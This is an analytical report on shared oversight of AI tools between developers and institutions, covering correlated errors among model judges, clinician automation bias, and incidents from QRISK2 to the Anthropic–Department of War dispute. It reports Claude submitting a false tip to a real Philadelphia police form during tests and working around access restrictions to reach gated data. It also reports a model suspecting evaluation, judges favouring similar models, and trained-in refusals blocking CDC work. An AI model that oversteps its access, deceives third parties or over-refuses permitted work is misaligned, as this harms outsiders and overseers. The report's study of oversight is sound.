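| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A judge with 92% accuracy would repeat about one in twelve of another judge's mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but it repeats about six in ten when the correlation between their errors is 0.56. Choosing a different developer's model hardly helped, because errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies as they were among the Gemini models.

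The small models' errors were almost unrelated to the frontier models' errors (0.07), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Adding them to the six frontier judges made the vote slightly more accurate, though still less accurate than that of the best three. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best. A weak checker that makes different errors therefore seems most useful where strong checkers make more errors.

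*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for joint misses to test how much pairing models from different families reduces them. The study covered 15 open-weight models on five datasets, mostly using *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall. The correlation accounts for only about half of the joint misses, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A hospital choosing a second model should therefore check its accuracy on the hospital's own cases before considering who built it.

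Large panels of models have similar problems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 models with unrelated errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with unrelated errors would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and the test included many pairs on which people disagree.

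Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems. On graduate-level science questions, universal failure became a serious problem only when Chen removed the multiple-choice options. When 67 models choose from a short list, at least one will often pick the right answer by luck. A discharge summary has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make a second model look like a better safeguard than it is.

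### Using one model to check another

A hospital could ask one company's model to check drafts written by another's. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether the two models would make the same errors. It tested groups of three models on clinical questions, and all three chose the same wrong option on between 1.5% and 9% of questions, depending on the group and the material they were given. Giving models retrieved documents to consult did not reliably reduce these shared errors, and in three of the groups it made them slightly more common. One possible reason is that the models all read the same misleading passage.

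Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Using a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialised model for scoring work against set criteria, and found that the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

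Models also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and found this pattern in all nine, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A hospital that used a Claude model to score drafts by another Claude model should therefore expect inflated scores, and would need clinicians to mark a sample as well.

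A checker can also score well on average without being able to tell good notes from bad. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Many models that looked adequate on average tended to give both notes the same verdict, and one model could flag too many correct notes in one language and miss too many errors in another. A hospital could test its checker the same way, with two drafts that are identical except that one omits the blood thinner.

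Gorbett and colleagues offer a cheaper test that needs no expert to supply the right answers. The hospital would ask both models separately whether the record shows that the patient should continue warfarin, and whether it shows that she should stop. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test misses a shared error if both models confidently choose the wrong option. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of two models' shared errors on most of their datasets.

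An ordinary program that compares the list of medicines in the record with the list in the draft would do only a small part of the job, but its errors would be mostly unrelated to a language model's. It would still inherit any mistake in the record.

Reusing the developer's benchmark gives even less protection than using a similar model. If the hospital reruns HealthBench, it will miss everything HealthBench doesn't cover, just as Anthropic did. The rerun might still be useful if it shows that the vendor's product performs worse than the bare model.

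Tests by either side are also weaker if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release model very often considered that it might be under evaluation. A hospital has an advantage here because, for the model, a trial run on current patients is much like ordinary use.

### Doctors who review faulty AI advice

A human reviewer is likely to be more independent of a model than a second model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, which found that doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other's. Doctors can lose that independence once they see the model's answer.

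In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI. Systematically biased advice made them less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in clinical practice.

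The newer trials use language models. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation was probably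 larger.

The training amounted to a long warning, and it did not make the doctors immune. But all of them had received it, so the trial didn't test whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

#### Whether explanations help

Explanations have a mixed record. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The draft for a patient who stayed three weeks is harder to check, so a doctor is most likely to trust it even though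 it is also the most likely to leave something out.

Citations, which let the doctor look up the source of a statement, seem more promising. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested them with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with their sources, judged whether the sources supported them, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

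| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: share who switched to the AI's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: share who kept their own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The physicians were good at rejecting wrong advice that had no apparent support, but poor at rejecting it when a source seemed to back it up. The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the apparent support at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a discharge tool that links each sentence to a note in the record probably would not make omissions easier to see, because a missing medicine has no sentence to link.

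Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI alone outperformed most of them. Its help brought no average improvement because they gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident. A hospital can't assume that its doctors trust an AI too much or that they trust it too little, so a test with planted faults should also count the correct AI statements that doctors change.

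The findings of these trials apply fairly directly to the doctor who signs discharge summaries, though a doctor on a busy ward has less time per case. They apply less well to a review board, which judges a tool over weeks and can look at hundreds of results. But a board also reads advice with supporting evidence, namely the vendor's test results, so it would be reasonable to check whether members look less hard for faults after reading a favourable report.

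### When one checker has seen the other's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own diagnosis, and scored 254 completed cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea in this trial. Keeping the two judgements separate matters more when the aim is to catch the AI's mistakes.

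The order had a much bigger effect on the AI. When it went second, its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer. But in a later analysis of 58 cases, cited by Amoei and colleagues, the AI listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. Instructions alone are evidently not enough to keep a model's analysis independent. A hospital that wants an independent check should have the second model list the patient's medicines from the record before it receives the draft. A board could apply the same rule to itself by choosing its tests, and ideally running them, before it reads the vendor's results.

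The trial provides less evidence on whether people take less care when they know someone else will check their work, as the theory of shared effort predicts. The 75% figure for doctors without AI came from the first answers of doctors who consulted the AI second, and they knew they would see its opinion. If that made them less careful, the trial overstates how much the AI helped. A comparison with a third group that had no AI would have shown whether they were less careful.

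### Measuring the overlap in a hospital

Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting an AI tool, each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with the tool's. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without help, the tool would work on the same cases, and experts would sort the results into cases both got right, cases only one got wrong, and cases both got wrong. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

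In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.7%. The correlation is only about 0.10, but it roughly doubles joint failures because both error rates are low.

Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The estimates are so imprecise that, at the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. As with rare errors, hospitals would have to pool their cases or accept a looser threshold.

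The overlap can also look very different depending on who checks whom. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared doctors with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before seeing the model's answers, most senior doctors were wrong on 17 cases, while the model was wrong on four. The model was right on 13 of those 17, so it would have been a valuable check on the doctors. The other four were the model's only errors, so the doctors would have been of little use as a check on it. Four cases are too few to prove much, and rare diseases favour a system trained on a wide range of text. Still, as models improve, their remaining errors may increasingly be ones that people miss too.

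None of these studies compares oversight by a developer alone, by an institution alone and by both together. A trial could do so by planting the same faults in copies of a tool and randomly assigning the copies to the three arrangements. With the illustrative rates used earlier, where the developer alone misses 20% of faults and the two together miss 11.5%, researchers would need about 290 faults in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because one team's results on different faults are not independent. If the joint arrangement missed more faults than the two sides' separate results predicted, the likely reason would be that each side had relied on the other.

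## Incidents in which a fault passed between the two sides

Nobody appears to have run such a trial, but official documents and companies' accounts describe some faults in enough detail to show how everyone missed them. The oldest case involves a simple risk score in English general practice. The newest involves a frontier model that sent a false tip to a police force that had never bought the model.

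### QRISK2 in English general practice

The company ClinRisk developed QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. TPP, a health-record vendor, built it into SystmOne, the record system that about 2,600 GP practices used. SystmOne could fill in the formula's inputs from the patient's record, but from 2009 it sometimes did so incorrectly.

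GP records store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes, so someone had to match the codes in one set to those in the other. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP blamed codes that were missing from the tool before it was integrated, and then errors in the matching. If the code for rheumatoid arthritis had no match, for instance, the calculator would have treated a patient with the disease as though she didn't have it, and her score would have been too low.

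Official sources place the fault in the connection between the two products. According to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), the QRISK2 calculators in other companies' systems and on the public website were unaffected. In a letter to practices, which the GPs' magazine Pulse reprinted as *In full* (Geddes), NHS England said the score was also unaffected if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand. The formula and the records were therefore both sound, and the fault arose when SystmOne connected them.

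TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 per practice. The medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low. Geddes adds that the average difference between old and corrected scores was fairly small, and that the main danger was to patients whose score had moved across the treatment threshold. The threshold for statins had been 10% since 2014. A patient with a true risk of 11% and a recorded risk of 9% could have missed out on a drug that prevents heart attacks.

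ClinRisk knew which codes the formula needed, TPP knew which codes its system stored, and the GP knew the patient. A GP who saw 9% on the screen had no particular reason to doubt it. TPP was best placed to catch the fault, by scoring a few hundred records in SystmOne and again by hand, then comparing the results. A practice could have made the same comparison for a few patients using the free website. If SystmOne had scored 1,500 of its patients, 100 of them wrongly, a random check of ten would have had about an even chance of including an error. Some 2,600 practices could have run that check at any time in seven years, but none is recorded as having reported a problem. The practices did not provide 2,600 independent checks, because each would have had to think of the same unusual test.

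TPP identified the errors in April 2016. The MHRA learned of them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. The first lists GPs received had about 20 patients each, because they covered only scores since October 2015. TPP switched the calculator off in May, on the MHRA's instructions, and had a corrected version working in June. But GP leaders said in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months. If they were right, someone at TPP had doubts about the tool well before April, while GPs were still using it.

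TPP worked with the regulator and the NHS's information centre on new code matches, and told Pulse that the corrected tool had been externally validated. It also funded payments to practices, at £6.50 for each affected patient whose care they reviewed, which would total about £1.7 million if every practice claimed. According to NHS Health Check guidance, ClinRisk now gives the codes behind the successor, QRISK3, to companies that license it. That should make it easier to match the codes correctly, though ClinRisk may have had other reasons for sharing them.

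Similar faults have occurred since. TPP agreed in June 2016 to an in-depth review of its systems, which already contained another fault. TPP's system failed to pass on objections to health data sharing that 150,000 patients made between March 2015 and June 2018, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Monday 2nd July 2018* (2018). The review may not have covered data sharing. In 2025, users of the messaging tool Accurx mistakenly picked the code for a completed vaccination instead of the code for an invitation, which put false vaccinations into about 57,000 records at 337 practices (Hansard's *Thursday 17th July 2025* (2025)). That December, a health minister was asked about the safety of two large record systems and replied that the NHS organisations that adopt them are responsible for assessing them, and that the government does no central assessment (Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*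 (2025)).

QRISK2 is much simpler than a frontier model. A discharge-summary tool has the same kind of connection between the vendor's software and the model, but a fault there would probably be harder to find. QRISK2 gives one right answer for each patient, so anyone could expose the fault by entering the data twice. Two drafts of a discharge summary can differ for harmless reasons, so a difference between them would not necessarily reveal a fault.

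### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual because of three bugs in the software that runs the models, according to a postmortem Anthropic published that September. The models themselves had not changed. One bug, from 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

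Many users saw no problem, while others got one poor answer after another because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same wrong server. Those affected could tell that something was wrong but not what. Anthropic could see its servers, but its quality tests did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had trouble finding examples to study. The same rules protect patients' notes, so a hospital would not want Anthropic to drop them.

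Only Anthropic could have prevented the bugs or fixed them. Pinning the model version would not have helped a hospital with a discharge tool on Sonnet 4, because the version stayed the same. The hospital would also probably not have noticed the problem. With 30,000 discharges a year, it would produce about 82 drafts a day. At a rate of 0.8%, the bug would have affected about two drafts every three days, many of which would have read normally. On Amazon Bedrock, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, it would have affected about one a week. A vendor serving forty such hospitals directly from Anthropic would have had about 26 affected drafts a day, enough to see a pattern if doctors reported them and someone compared the reports. Any doctor would have noticed stray Thai characters, and a simple program could have caught them.

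Anthropic began a full investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent, and fixed the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug started. The fix took about two more weeks to reach every cloud platform. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

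### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information. One is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The other is VA GPT, which the department created itself, so the department is an intermediary as well as a deploying institution. Clinicians were using both tools to write notes and summarise care. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) concludes that the department had provided them for clinical use without oversight or safeguards.

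The department did have a working process for similar software. It classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact" under the federal rules, which triggered testing and monitoring. It did not class the chat tools this way, so those requirements did not apply to them, although staff used them for much the same work. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and left responsibility with the individual user. The inspectors rejected the comparison because, unlike a search engine, a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

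Different parts of the department had useful knowledge. Its technology office had warned in 2023 that generative AI could seriously affect veterans' safety. One AI leader told the inspectors that neither tool was built for clinical work. The department's patient safety centre knew how to track medical errors, but the AI leaders did not coordinate with it when they introduced the tools, and the centre's AI lead recalled a single meeting. The inspectors interviewed the department's leaders but not its suppliers, so it is unclear what Microsoft knew about the clinical use. Because they were outside the department, neither Microsoft nor the developer of an underlying model could have counted the errors in veterans' notes.

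The department's two small AI teams could have closed the gap by classifying clinical use of the chat tools as high-impact. One of their leaders said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That was a fair reading of the instruction to agencies in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 to remove needless bureaucracy, but not of the memorandum's requirements for high-impact uses.

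The inspectors began work in October 2025 and thought the problem serious enough to publish a warning before they had finished. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 15 January, reported that the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve generative AI risks. The full report followed in June. The department has since added a patient safety representative to its AI assessment committee and plans an AI category in its error-reporting system. It aims to finish its new guidance by April 2027, 15 months after the warning. It has already turned on web search in Copilot Chat, a feature the tool lacked when the inspectors reviewed it.

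VA OIG identifies no patient harmed by the tools. The inspectors searched the department's safety-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the department could not tell which notes AI had helped write. In a study the inspectors cite, 1.5% of sentences in AI-written notes contained inventions, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At those rates, about one in eight twenty-sentence notes would contain a serious invention before review. The study used older models, and clinicians presumably correct many errors, but it is hard to believe that nothing worth reporting happened.

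The inspectors also used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used evaluated prompts and checked the output against the originals. An institution can evidently keep using a general-purpose tool with safeguards in place.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Philadelphia Police Department had not deployed Claude and had no part in testing it.

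The police received the tip with no indication that it came from an AI. Their website marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic knew it was running a model on live websites but did not notice this submission for ten weeks. Only Anthropic could have prevented the submission, for example by stopping the model from sending forms to real sites. The police's spam filter limited the damage and so acted as a kind of second layer, though they built it to catch human pranksters and advertisers.

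*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and called the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and the Associated Press date the call to 7 October. The police described the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" as unacceptable. If the 7 October date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the problem and nine more to report it. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only about six days, while better monitoring of the test would have shortened it far more.

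Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and others, some involving federal, state and local agencies. In some cases, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. It notified each agency, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the police made a statement.

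The police were in a worse position than a hospital that buys a drafting tool, because they had no contract with Anthropic and the limited notice terms that developers offer protect only customers. A family doctor who receives an AI-drafted discharge summary from a hospital similarly relies on the text without an agreement with the vendor or the developer.

### Gaps, blind spots and late warnings

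| Case | Main failure | Time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 | Oversight gap | About seven years | Vendor |
| Claude, 2025 | Shared blind spot | About four weeks | Developer, after users complained |
| Veterans Affairs | Oversight gap | Unknown | Inspector general |
| Philadelphia police | Late information | 72 days | Developer |

The QRISK2 and VA chat tool cases involved different kinds of oversight gap. The QRISK2 case lacked a technical test of how two products worked together, which TPP could have run once for everyone. The VA had not decided how staff might use a general-purpose tool, and no supplier could have made that decision for the department.

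The Claude case is only partly a shared blind spot. Anthropic was testing quality and users were judging it every day, but both struggled to detect the fault because it was intermittent and many affected answers looked normal. The blind spot also lasted longer because Anthropic and its users did not have the same information. The original Epic sepsis model is a purer example.

The labels matter because the failures call for different responses. Someone assigned to test the connection between QRISK2 and SystmOne might well have found the fault in 2009. But assigning someone at a hospital to monitor the quality of Claude's answers would have helped little in August 2025, because that person would have seen only one bad draft every day or two.

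### Why incidents are a poor guide to how often oversight works

No local review board found the fault in any of these cases, but incident reports would make local boards look useless even if they were good. In the earlier example, the developer misses 20 of 100 faults, and the hospital, whose misses are unrelated to the developer's, catches 14 of those 20. Six faults reach patients. Someone who studied only those six would find that the hospital had failed every time, although it had stopped 70% of the faults that reached it. The other 14 would probably appear only in committee minutes or in an email asking the vendor to fix something before launch.

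Nobody knows how many deployments these four incidents came from, and four among a thousand would be a much higher rate than four among a million. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that there was no public figure for the number of digital tools in the NHS until they asked for one, and even their count is incomplete. Even for QRISK2, the figure of 260,000 patients is an estimate based on about 100 records per practice, and it isn't enough to calculate an error rate without the total number of scores.

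Which cases are publicly known also depends on who looked for faults and who chose to publish them. TPP and Anthropic found three of the four problems themselves, and Anthropic published detailed accounts of two. A developer that monitored its models less closely, or kept its findings private, would have a cleaner public record. The VA case is public because the department, unlike most private hospital groups, has an inspector general who has the power to investigate and routinely publishes the results.

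None of the four cases comes from a bank. US examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether such faults are rarer in banks or only less visible.

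## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on use

Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, have argued since autumn 2025 over which of them should decide how to use Claude. The developer and the institution did not argue over this in any of the earlier cases. The department wants to use Claude for anything the law allows and considers its own review sufficient. Anthropic wants to keep two limits. Their lawsuits have produced an unusually full public record of how a developer and a large customer divide control of a model.

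### What Anthropic controlled before the dispute

The most detailed account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

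Claude Gov has weaker protections than the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov's screening software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The department's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the department used the model. If an analyst had broken the limits, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only by being told.

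For two years the department treated none of this as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

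Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

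Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

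Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, and the wider orders, on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them describing this as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to keeping judges out of military purchasing during a conflict.

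Judge Lin's August order made her decision on the first designation final. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement could be true even if the government was obeying her order, because the second designation was still in force. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September.

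### The department's argument

The department argues that the elected government should decide how the military uses AI. Congress sets the legal limits on war and surveillance, and the president and his appointees choose what to do within them. In the department's view, a company that adds its own limits is making policy that voters cannot change. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

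In the passages that Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reprints, the D.C. Circuit majority takes both sides' fears seriously. An overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and an unconstrained one might invent a target. The judges concluded that the president and the Secretary of War must weigh those risks.

The department also argues that a supplier's veto endangers operations. Michael claimed that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, the arrangement was a bad one, because a commander who needs an answer in minutes can't wait for a company's executives to confer, and the executives would know little about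 the situation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

Michael's other example was a remark by an Anthropic executive, who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeal ruling, cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use. The documents don't show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. The department heard of the remark through an intermediary, and a question about reliability could easily have been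 relayed as a threat to withdraw.

Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model are a more serious concern because they take effect automatically. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

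### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argues that a developer knows things about its model that the customer doesn't. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and failures. He said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

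He objected to surveillance partly because he considered the law out of date. Congress wrote the existing rules before AI could analyse information about Americans on this scale, so a use might be lawful only because nobody had foreseen it. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic also claims that it is free to decline work, as any supplier is. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

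Anthropic's technical knowledge supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude misidentifies targets is a factual question that the department could test, and Anthropic could drop the limit once the model was good enough. But a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, so most of the objection to surveillance would remain however well Claude worked. That objection is mainly moral and political, and engineers have no special authority on such questions. Anthropic did not separate its technical reasons very clearly from its moral and political ones. It also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

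"Lawful use" is a weak safeguard where no law applies, but the department is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Congress could settle the surveillance question for every supplier. Neither court decided whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons.

### Whether Anthropic could watch or alter a deployed model

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its limits. That risk would have been a good reason to remove Claude from military systems immediately.

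The Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that once the Department of War has deployed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. The deployed model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new one to change Claude's behaviour. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

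The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version of Claude. Judge Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try to do that. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings outsiders can't readily inspect.

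The memorandum's main technical claim was therefore wrong, and Anthropic could have corrected it in one reply. But the department did not share the memorandum until after Anthropic had sued. The department's rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. He explained that a reorganisation had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. The episode is evidence against relying only on the institution's own assessment when the developer has the facts, though it shows little about how well other staff test AI for military use.

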